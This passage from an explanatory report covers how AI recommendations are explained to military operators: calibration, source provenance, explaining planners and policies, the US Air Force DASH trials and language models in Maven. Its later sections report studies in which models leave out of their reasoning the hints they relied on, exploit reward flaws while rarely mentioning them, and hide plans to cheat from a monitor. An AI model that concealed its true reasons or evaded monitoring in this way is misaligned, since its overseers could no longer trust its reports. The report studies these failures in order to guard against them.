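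Nobody in a war knows exactly how many launchers are on a road, so a single corrected figure would also be misleading. If anywhere from 10 to 40 of the 1,000 vehicles could be military, between 16% and 44% of the system's flags would be correct. A display could show this range with a count of past results, such as "about 3 in 10 flags on this road have been correct". Whether that is enough to act on also depends on how much harm an error would do and whether the operator can still make another check.

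### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the vehicles it labels with 80% confidence, it should label 80% correctly. Testers can check this with a reliability diagram, which groups the outputs by confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. According to *VOLTA* (2026), a calibrated system's results follow the diagonal, and any departure from it is miscalibration. Points below the diagonal mean the system is overconfident.

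The usual summary is the expected calibration error. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines it as the expected gap between accuracy and confidence. Suppose a system gives 600 labels with 95% confidence, of which 510 (85%) are right, and 400 labels with 70% confidence, of which 280 (70%) are right. The error is

(0.6 × 0.10) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.06.

The overall error of six percentage points can cause harm because all of it comes from the labels that operators are most likely to accept without checking.

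A simple correction called temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number, T, before the software converts them into percentages. Testers choose the T that best fits labelled images they have set aside. If T is 2, the truck's 87% becomes 65%. The labels stay in the same order, so the correction changes the system's stated confidence but not the number of mistakes it makes.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that modern networks were much more overconfident than older ones, although some newer designs are better calibrated on familiar data. Networks can also be underconfident. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of brain scans, a temperature setting (T) of about 0.62 raised one network's stated confidence and cut its calibration error from about 0.066 to 0.020.

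Good calibration does not guarantee a useful score. If 2% of the vehicles on a road are military, a system that gave every vehicle a 2% chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the operator tell them apart. An average can also hide opposite errors. If a system gives 50 labels in the desert and 50 in a town, all with 80% confidence, and gets 48 and 32 right, it is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is right 96% of the time in the desert and only 64% of the time in the town.

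A system's calibration can also fail in a new place. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) argues that calibrated confidence should stay reliable on new data of the same kind as the training data. Armed forces can rarely count on such data, because the enemy moves, camouflages its vehicles and builds decoys.

### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

A system needs a way to warn the operator when an input is unlike its training data. One method measures how far the network's internal values for a new image are from those for the training images, and raises a warning beyond a certain distance. Another runs the image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off, and treats widely varying answers as a sign of uncertainty. Testers must choose a warning threshold for either method. If they set it so that 5% of familiar images trigger a warning, an operator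 who sees 1,000 familiar vehicles will get about 50 needless warnings and may start to ignore them. The system may also fail to warn the operator about a decoy that closely resembles a real launcher.

Shaya's radar experiments show why operators cannot rely on the confidence score for this. The network's training images showed 30 vehicle types from the angle used in the test, but showed the other 10 types only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9% of the test images of those 10 types and mislabelled 89.5% as one of the 30 types. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, although the published results report only label counts, not confidence scores. The network did much better on the 30 types, so it would have seemed competent at that angle to a user.

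As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests that the system check whether its library holds images for each candidate label from a similar angle, and pass the case to an analyst if it does not. The system can usually do this because it knows the angle from which it took the image. The on-screen warning could read "no reference images of this launcher within 30 degrees of this view", which gives the operator a specific reason for doubt. The check needs no change to the network, but it catches only the kinds of unfamiliarity that somebody has thought to record.

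### Showing where the information came from and how old it is

All these methods explain a result in terms of the network's inputs. If a classifier labels a building from a satellite image, a perfect heat map might highlight its roof and loading bays. It could not show that the building had become a school, as the one in Minab had, because the database entry recording its former use was not part of the image. Applying SHAP to the whole recommendation would not necessarily help either. It might correctly show that "listed as a military facility" contributed most of the score, but it would show the listing's age only if the designers had included that as an input.

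Operators can spot an old entry only if the display shows the provenance of each piece of information separately. The following example is invented.

| Information | Source | Age of the observation | Last check by an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building is a military depot | Facilities database | 11 years | 9 years ago |
| The building is still standing | Satellite image | 2 days | None |
| The building is a clinic | Public map | 5 months | None |

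A single line reading "updated 2 days ago" would be true of the image but dangerously misleading about the depot. The display should give the date when somebody observed each fact, since a computer may have copied an 11-year-old entry into a new file yesterday. It should also show when several entries come from one original source, so that an analyst doesn't mistake three copies for three confirmations.

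The TADMUS prototype showed how old each alert was, rather than when it occurred, because officers wanted to know its age and would otherwise have had to work it out. It showed current data in a bright colour and greyed out older data.

A label on the screen can be much older than the track it is attached to. Radar software sometimes loses an aircraft and later joins a new track to the old one, and the new track can inherit the old one's point of origin and assumed intent. The position may be two seconds old while the assumed intent is 20 minutes old. If the software has joined the wrong tracks, the intent belongs to another aircraft. With a mark such as "inherited from an earlier track", the officer would know to check.

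Information from a second source can change how accurate evidence should be interpreted. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece, Cerutti and colleagues (2019) imagine software that detects violence in video from a public market. A heat map would correctly highlight the sudden movements. But nearby microphones have recorded rhythmic chanting, and a person who knows the region recognises a harmless dance. Preece and colleagues propose an explanation with layers that people can open as needed. *Traceability* covers the features in the video and sound that produced the label, *justification* covers what the activity means, and *assurance* covers whether the system considered harmless alternatives.

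The system has to keep the dates and sources of its data during processing, but older databases may never have recorded them. When a date is missing, the screen should show "date unknown" as prominently as it would show a date, since an analyst may take an empty field to mean that nothing is wrong.

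## Explaining why a machine chose a course of action

An operator may have accurate, time-stamped facts on the screen and still not know why the software recommends one route for an aircraft over another. A course of action is a plan that states what is to be done, by which units and in what order. Unlike a label such as "launcher", which someone can eventually verify, a plan can only be judged better or worse than other plans, depending on what the commander wants. To explain a course of action, a system has to give the goal it was pursuing, the consequences it predicted and the alternatives it rejected.

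In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2021), Sado, Loo and colleagues treat explaining a machine's choice of action as a separate field from explaining how a classifier used its data. Their example is a robot that has explored an area and then answers a supervisor's questions. It should be able to list the alternatives it considered, give its reasons for what it did, and describe where events departed from the plan.

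How much of this a system can report depends on how it chooses actions. A planner keeps a model of the world, predicts the results of possible actions, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal, so its records can include rejected plans. Software trained by reinforcement learning repeatedly acts in a simulation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. The result, called a policy, often turns the current situation directly into an action without comparing plans, in which case somebody has to reconstruct the reasons from the policy's behaviour.

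The same invented example illustrates all the methods below. An uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft can take one of two routes towards the area it has to observe. Route A brings it 16 km closer, burns 8 litres of fuel and passes over a town for three minutes. Route B brings it 10 km closer, burns 4 litres and avoids the town. The software recommends Route B.

### Asking "why not?" and "what if?"

A contrastive explanation compares the recommended plan with the one the operator had in mind.

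1. The operator asks why the aircraft should not fly over the town.
2. The software turns the question into a condition, that the route must cross the town, and plans again.
3. It shows the best route that meets the condition beside the original. Route A would bring the aircraft 6 km closer, burn 4 litres more and spend three minutes over the town.

If the operator suggests an alternative route that isn't possible, the software can name the rule that blocks it, such as an airspace closure. Sometimes the operator's alternative is better, because many planning programs search only some of the possible plans.

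A trained policy may have no planner to rerun, but the software can force the policy to take the other action first, simulate what follows, and compare the outcomes. The comparison is only as accurate as the simulator, and *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which presents an AI tool for generating and evaluating tactical plans, notes that military simulations still differ from the real world. A planner is similarly limited to what its model contains. If its map leaves out a village under Route B, either kind of explanation will report zero minutes over civilians.

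A counterfactual explanation changes the situation rather than the plan. In the example, the software would switch to Route A if the flight over the town took less than two minutes. The operator can check that time, which may have changed with the wind. The software would also switch if Route A brought the aircraft more than 18 km closer. Both statements are true, but an operator who sees only the second may never think about the town. Designers therefore have to choose which counterfactuals to display, and should put those involving harm to people first.

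### Imitating a policy with a simpler model

Engineers can also fit a readable model to a policy's behaviour. They run the policy through many simulated situations, record what it does in each, and train a decision tree or a set of rules to make the same choices. One rule might be "if crossing a town would take more than two minutes, go round it". They then count how often the readable model and the policy agree in new situations.

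*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) used logical rules in this way. The researchers trained agents in two simulated settings, a warehouse where they had to cooperate and a contest in which two agents defended a location that a third tried to reach. They fitted rules at several points during training and used them to compare the agents and measure which features mattered to the agents' choices. This could help a developer see when an agent picked up a bad habit.

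An operator should be more careful with such rules, because an overall rate of agreement can mislead just as an overall accuracy figure can. If a decision tree matches the policy in 950 of 1,000 situations, but in only 20 of the 40 with civilians nearby, it misdescribes the policy to the operator in half the cases involving civilians.

Engineers can avoid the problem by letting the decision tree control the aircraft, so that the screen shows the rules the aircraft follows. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) cites work that compresses policies into decision trees for this purpose. The tree may perform worse than the original policy, and experiments are needed to test whether people make better decisions with it.

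### Summaries of typical behaviour

Before a mission, a commander has to predict how an aircraft will behave in hundreds of situations and cannot study an explanation for each. A summary picks out a few simulated episodes that show the policy's typical behaviour. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* describes some methods that pick out situations where the agents' behaviour differs greatly, and others that use the policy's uncertainty over actions to summarise its main behaviours.

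The software can choose episodes in which the policy predicts very different results from its best and worst actions. In open sky, the predicted scores might range from 3.8 to 4, so the choice of action hardly matters. Near a mountain, they might range from −6 to 4, so the software would include that episode.

This method can leave out situations that the commander badly needs to see. For example, a policy that has never learned to recognise a hospital may give every route past it about the same score. The software would then classify the situation as unimportant and omit it from the summary. People who know the mission should add episodes of their own, especially ones with civilians or friendly forces nearby.

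### Breaking a score into its parts

Reward decomposition shows how much each goal contributed to a choice. The designers keep the rewards for different goals separate during training, and the network learns to predict each of them. For the reconnaissance aircraft,

Q(s,a) = Q_progress(s,a) + Q_fuel(s,a) + Q_civilian risk(s,a).

Here, s is the situation and a is an action. Q(s,a) is the total future reward the software predicts if the aircraft takes that action and then follows its policy. Each term on the right is the part of that total from one goal. The software picks the action with the highest total.

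| | Progress | Fuel | Civilian risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 8 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| Route B | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| B's advantage over A | −3 | +1 | +3 | +1 |

From the totals alone, the operator would learn only that one route scored 4 and the other 3. The breakdown shows that Route B gives up progress to reduce the risk to civilians and save fuel. The gain in civilian safety exactly cancels the lost progress, so the choice comes down to fuel. If the screen displayed "Route B chosen to protect civilians", it would leave out fuel, the deciding factor.

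Sado and colleagues mention a related method called minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Route B is 3 points worse on progress. Its 3-point advantage in civilian safety only equals that disadvantage, so the list must also include its 1-point advantage in fuel. This method keeps the display short when a plan has a dozen components.

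The breakdown is more faithful than a tree fitted afterwards because the software chooses by the total. But each part is still the output of an opaque network. The operator cannot tell from the figure of −3 why the software predicts that much risk, or whether its map of the town is current.

The breakdown also hides who set the weights. In this example, the designers gave the aircraft half a point per kilometre of progress and took away a quarter of a point per litre of fuel and one point per minute over the town. They had therefore decided that a minute over a town is worth 2 km of progress. If they had charged half a point per minute instead, Route A would score

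8 − 2 − (3 × 0.5) = 4.5,

and the software would recommend flying over the town. The new breakdown would look just as reasonable as the old one. The choice changes when the charge falls below two-thirds of a point per minute, since 8 − 2 − (3 × ⅔) = 4.

*AGAMOTTO* describes rewards in military simulations as "defined arbitrarily", though probably tied to control of terrain, destruction of enemies and loss of friendly troops, a list that does not include civilians. A breakdown of the rewards can show only the goals that the designers included, so an operator cannot tell from it that a goal is missing. The law leaves it to a person to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but a commander who accepts a total score may be adopting a trade-off that an engineer chose years earlier.

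A better display would show each measured quantity beside its score ("3 minutes over the town: −3"), name the office that approved the weights, and warn when a small change in one weight would reverse the recommendation.

### Learned air-combat tactics

Researchers have applied several of these methods to simulated fighter aircraft. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, which BAE Systems funded, groups an agent's rewards by meaning and then breaks down its choices. Its two use cases show how AI experts and others could use the result to evaluate and debug the agent. *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* looks for patterns across combat scenarios instead of explaining single moves, and reports that this identified strengths and weaknesses in an agent's tactics. Both papers are mainly useful to people who build and check such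 agents.

In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (2025), Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues examined how to explain the decisions of several aircraft that learn to act together. They reviewed existing explanation methods and adapted several to different simulated air-combat scenarios to see what each revealed about the trained models. According to SUPSI, the Swiss university whose institute carried out the research, the work comes from a long collaboration with the Swiss defence department, and a study by Selmonaj and Antonucci won the best paper award at a NATO symposium.

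The tests were on software agents, and the study's summary mentions no pilots, commanders or other human participants, so the study is not evidence that the explanations improve anyone's decisions. Selmonaj and colleagues also propose using the explanations to train military personnel. This is plausible, since a trainee has time to study why an aircraft turned away, but a trainer would first want to know whether the explanation is correct.

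### Explaining a swarm

A swarm's behaviour is harder to explain than a single aircraft's because it comes from many separate choices. Suppose ten drones leave one side of a search area uncovered. Each may have had a good reason to move, such as avoiding the drone beside it, but a list of these reasons would not tell the operator why the gap opened. If each drone decides using only what it can detect, the order of events can also differ from one run to the next.

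The most relevant research uses small teams of simulated agents. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) produced summaries of a team's behaviour and answers to questions about it. In a user study, participants given these explanations answered more questions about the agents correctly. The method works from samples of the agents' behaviour and needs no access to their inner workings, so a buyer could use it on a supplier's closed system. However, it may miss behaviour absent from the samples.

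That method covered teams under central control. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended it to agents that decide separately. Their summaries show which tasks come before others and which need agents to cooperate, without implying a single fixed sequence. They tested the method on two learning algorithms in four simulated settings and then on people, who performed better with the explanations and took no longer to respond. This is the best evidence among these studies, although the participants were not supervising weapons in an attack.

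Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, extracted strategies from agents' actions and asked people how explainable the strategies seemed. This is a weaker measure, because people can find an explanation clear without being able to predict what the agents will do next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* used trained agents in the video game StarCraft II and identified individual habits, such as fleeing, and group tactics, such as concentrating fire on one opponent. A label like "grouping" could help a supervisor recognise what a swarm is doing, but it doesn't explain why.

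### CADET and Deep Green

Armed forces were trying to automate planning long before the current methods existed. Work on CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, began in 1996 with US Army funding, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later supported it. Staff officers entered the units on both sides, a map and the main activities of a brigade's plan. CADET broke the activities into smaller tasks, assigned units, routes and times, predicted how the enemy would react, and added a response. It also estimated losses and fuel use.

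CADET's main output was a chart showing what each unit would do, where and when, so an officer could inspect the plan in detail and see some of its predicted consequences. The outputs did not compare the plan with alternatives, and CADET picked tasks by rules of thumb. An officer who wanted to know why the plan avoided the northern road, for example, would have had to work out the answer.

In one experiment, eight majors and lieutenant colonels took turns planning by hand and with a system built around CADET. They changed little in the system's plans, which the experimenters took as a sign of agreement. The officers may have agreed, but officers who cannot see the alternatives also have less reason to change a plan. In another experiment, nine officers graded plans without knowing which ones came from CADET. The average grades were statistically indistinguishable, although CADET's plans had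 taken about 0.4 person-hours each and the human ones about 16.

In DARPA's later Deep Green project, a commander sketched a plan on a screen, and a component called Blitzkrieg simulated how it might turn out. Another component, Crystal Ball, rated the possible futures by likelihood, usefulness and flexibility, updated them with reports from the field, and presented the best choices to the commander. The design gave commanders predicted consequences as reasons and let them test their own ideas. As with the aircraft's score, somebody has to decide what counts as useful and how much weight to give flexibility.

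### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force began a series of trials in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

The April trial covered the first step, deciding what could be done about an object or event. Battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software made about as many errors as people did. The Air Force let the developers choose the form of the output, so the trial set no common standard for giving reasons.

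In July, the tools ranked the aircraft and weapons available for a given target. Senior Airman Besner Carranza, a battle manager, said the AI explained its ranking in most cases, according to Executive Gov. The published accounts do not describe these explanations or say whether they helped anyone catch a mistake.

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's options were viable. He gave the example of the software matching an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud. A list of reasons for that choice might have accurately cited the weapon's range and availability, but the operator needed to know that the software had not considered the weather.

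A machine can produce more options than an operator has time to consider. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and an operator who spent ten seconds reading the explanation of each would need 50 minutes, which is too long in battle. A more useful tool would group similar plans, show one from each group and explain how they differ.

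In the September trial, DASH 3, the tools had to produce complete courses of action. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tool's plans were 97% viable, compared with 48% for plans made by people. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one. The comparison overstates the software's advantage, as the Air Force's trial director, Colonel John Ohlund, acknowledged to Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately stressed the human planners and given them unfamiliar problems, and the company behind the best tool had carefully prepared the data for it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

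According to Ohlund, the tools accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. A breakdown like the one for the reconnaissance aircraft could naturally use these as headings, but it is unclear from public reports whether operators saw one. Weather was again missing from the list. The simulation could not fully represent it, so the organisers added its effects by hand.

The request for proposals for DASH 3, which BidNet Direct reproduces, contained questions about how many decisions the human-machine teams would miss, how fast and accurate they would be, and how confident operators would be in the solutions. It had no question about whether operators understood why the software preferred a plan. Confidence is a poor substitute for that understanding because an operator can be confident in a bad plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the outputs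 were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. That trust would be justified if she could tell which parts of the solutions still needed work.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) describes a May 2026 trial that chained three tools from different developers. The first identified objects, the second matched forces to them, and the third produced courses of action. An explanation of the final plan has to cover the earlier steps too. If the first tool mistook a civilian vehicle for an enemy one, the third could still correctly explain why its plan suits an enemy vehicle. If each tool is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

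The Air Force ran another DASH trial before early September 2026 and collected data on operators' workload. Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that, according to an officer involved, the programme allows proven tools to move to the classified networks used in real operations. Before moving a tool, the Air Force could give battle managers some plans with a known flaw, such as using an infrared weapon in heavy cloud, and count how many they reject with and without the software's reasons on the screen.

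## Accounts written by language models

Planners and image classifiers need extra software to turn their numbers into reasons. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can write reasons in plain English for almost any answer, including a wrong one. An operator can read these reasons and ask questions about them, but cannot easily tell whether they are the real reasons for the answer.

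### Language models in Maven and Agent Network

The Maven Smart System uses language models through a Palantir product called AIP, according to CSIS. One AIP tool analyses documents users upload, another provides interactive assistants, and a third lets people who can't program build their own functions around a language model. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of image detections.

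Published accounts conflict on whether the models propose targets. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's model Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude does not directly recommend targets and is better understood as an interface to Maven's other parts, many of which are older. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, similarly says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that language models speed up the work around a decision but do not find targets in images. Both accounts could be partly true. The Arms Control Association reports that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, and a language model could pass such a request to a database and write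 up the result.

The model behind these tools may also have changed. After a contract dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A Marine Corps colonel confirmed in March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, Maven would use. Tests of one model's explanations would have to be repeated for its replacement.

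In June the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the network will give commanders "clearly presented options" within seconds and leave every decision to them, but it does not mention reasons for those options. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

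No official description confirms that either system attaches a written justification to each recommendation. Analysts very probably read such justifications anyway, because an assistant that answers questions will also explain a recommendation when asked. In Palantir's demonstrations, which NDTV summarises from a *Wired* report, an analyst questions a chatbot about unusual enemy activity. The false report about a Chinese ship shows that a chatbot's text can also reach commanders who don't know where it came from. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency guards against this by marking some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Readers can tell from the mark that no person prepared the product, but it doesn't help them judge the conclusion.

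### How an explanation can miss the real cause

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant whether a warehouse is in military or civilian use. The file contains a satellite image of trucks, some shipping records, and a note in which the analyst's commander calls the place a depot. The assistant answers "military" and cites the trucks. If it would have answered "civilian" without the commander's note, its answer depended on the note, which its explanation left out. The analyst then reports the commander's own opinion back to the commander as if it were independent evidence.

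A language model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer. The model generates text by calculating probabilities for the next word or part of a word, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. When an analyst asks for reasons, the model does the same thing with a longer text that includes its answer. Some traces of the earlier calculation remain available to it, but nothing ensures that the explanation reflects them. Training mostly rewards explanations that resemble those people write and approve of.

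Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out their working, or chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this working as input, so the working can influence the answer. It is therefore more likely to be faithful than a justification written afterwards, but something the model never writes down can still influence the answer.

### Tests with planted hints

Researchers don't know a model's true reasons, so they plant a reason themselves and compare the model's explanation with it.

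1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. In most of these, the hint must have caused the switch.
4. They count how often the model's reasoning mentions relying on the hint.

Some switches happen by chance. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions with four options each, the model switches to the hinted option 200 times and to one of the other two options 40 times. Chance alone would then account for about 20 of the 200 switches, which leaves 180 caused by the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 cases, the corrected rate is

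50 ÷ 180 = 28%.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for such biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether two reasoning models mentioned the hints they used, with six types of hint. Some were harmless, such as a user's opinion or a visual pattern. Others would be improper to use, such as an answer that the prompt described as obtained through unauthorised access. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions.

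In the same study, Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so an operator should not take a detailed account as a sign of honesty. The researchers also trained models in six simulated settings, each with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

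### Newer and less artificial tests

Reasoning models still mention what influenced their answers more often than older designs do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models hints based on other people's opinions. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the type of hint. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones while working on 445 logic puzzles. If this pattern holds in military software, a model might warn an analyst about a suspicious document but not mention that its answer depends on a useful-looking database entry that is nine years old.

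Planted hints are artificial, and results without them are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a confident argument each time, must be rationalising at least once. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, in 0.04%. These rates are not comparable with those from the hint tests, which count only cases where a known influence changed the answer, but they suggest that a good model rarely contradicts itself in this particular way.

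All these models are now old. A newer study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines reasoning models with downloadable weights and reports that their written reasoning can differ from the answers they give users. An operator who sees only the answer may therefore miss an influence that appears in the reasoning, so a buyer should ask which of the two the software shows.

There is still no standard measure of faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows that the result changes with the method used to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint, so a single percentage for "2026 models" would be misleading. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) proposes a way to measure faithfulness together with efficiency. Neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers appear to have published a hint test for the models in Maven. The hint in such a test could be a commander's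 opinion or an outdated entry.

### The case for written reasons

An unfaithful account can still be useful if the analyst can check its evidence. For example, if the assistant writes that six military trucks stood outside the warehouse on 4 March, the analyst can count them in the image, whatever produced the answer. Similarly, a judge can test a lawyer's evidence without knowing why the lawyer believes the client. For a decision about one target, sound evidence matters more than a faithful account of the model's calculation. Someone deciding where to trust the model has more need of a faithful account, because they have to predict what will influence the model next time.

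The analyst can also ask follow-up questions, which a heat map does not allow. The analyst could usefully ask what evidence points to civilian use, how old the image is, and which documents the assistant didn't use. An analyst with five minutes may learn more from three such questions than from a fixed display, provided the answers come with sources.

A model's written reasoning is also more reliable when the model needs it to reach an answer. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, gave models hints that took several steps to work out. It reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models almost always wrote out those steps. A complicated plan is therefore harder to produce without written reasoning than a one-word label is. The commander's note about the warehouse is the more dangerous kind of influence because a model can use it without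 working anything out.

The wording of a question can also distort the answer, because, as Manson points out, these models tend to agree with the person asking. If the analyst writes "this is a depot, isn't it?", the reply is weak evidence, and so is a changed answer after "are you sure?". Asking a neutral question in a new session, without the commander's note, is a better check.

### Four safeguards and what they miss

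Designers can add checks around a language model, and each covers a different part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it can establish | What it misses | Published test with military users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to source documents | Whether a document supports a statement | Whether the document influenced the answer, and whether it is true | None known |
| A second model as reviewer | Contradictions and unsupported statements | Errors that both models make | None known |
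| Separately computed evidence | Dates, distances and counts; which documents change the answer | Facts missing from the data | The US Navy's TADMUS displays, without a language model |
| Inspection of internal features | Part of what produced the answer | Much of the calculation, and whether the inputs are true | None known |

*Citations* are the easiest to use, but someone has to open them. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that about a quarter of the citations from four AI search engines did not fully support the sentences they accompanied. Current systems may do considerably better. But the model may have found even a correct citation after settling on its answer, like the trucks outside the warehouse.

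A citation is also limited to what the software can search. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the school in Minab in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. A language model with access only to that database could have cited the military entry correctly but would not have found the analyst's note. The screen should therefore show the provenance of each source and list the databases the search did not cover.

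*A second model* can compare every sentence of an account with its source much faster than a person can. Manson mentions a simpler version, in which the user asks the AI to check its answer before giving it. In both cases, the checker may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the account. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

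Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a second model reviews all 1,000. If the second model misses 10% of the errors, independently of the assistant, it would let 10 through. If it misses the half of the errors that it would have made itself and catches the rest, it would let 50 through. An operator who saw "verified by a second model" on those 50 answers would probably check them less carefully.

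Developers can also make a reviewer less useful by training the first model to satisfy it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that when the researchers penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and often cheated anyway. A supplier that trains a military assistant on officers' ratings of its explanations could similarly make the explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

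*Separately computed evidence* comes from ordinary software. A program can calculate the age of an image or the distance to the nearest hospital and display the figure directly, so the language model cannot miscopy it. This gives the operator accurate facts, but it does not show that the model used them.

Software can also test which documents the answer depended on. It removes the commander's note and asks the question again several times, because the model's answers vary. If the assistant answers "military" in nine of ten runs with the note and three of ten without it, the note had a large effect, regardless of the explanation the model gave. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a more efficient version that removes random groups of passages and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does with patches of an image. If two documents contain the same error,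 removing either one alone may change nothing, so the software has to remove related documents together. These tests take many runs, so they suit targets planned days ahead better than urgent ones.

*Inspection of internal features* looks for the causes of a model's answer inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In another example, a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, and the model worked backwards from it to produce steps that would fit. Both explanations would have looked normal to a reader.

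Inspecting a model's internals is the only one of the four methods that examines its calculation directly, but it is far from ready for operators to use. The Anthropic researchers got a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of expert work. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* cites an attempt to automate the search for discrepancies between a model's internal circuits and its written reasoning. For now, inspection is more useful to developers and testers, who can look for general tendencies such as deferring to a commander's opinion, but they need access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse.

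The published results of the Air Force's DASH trials cover the speed and quality of the plans, not the truth of any written reasons. Colonel John Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, according to an official Air Force article quoted by Breaking Defense (2026).

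## What experiments show about explanations and operators' decisions

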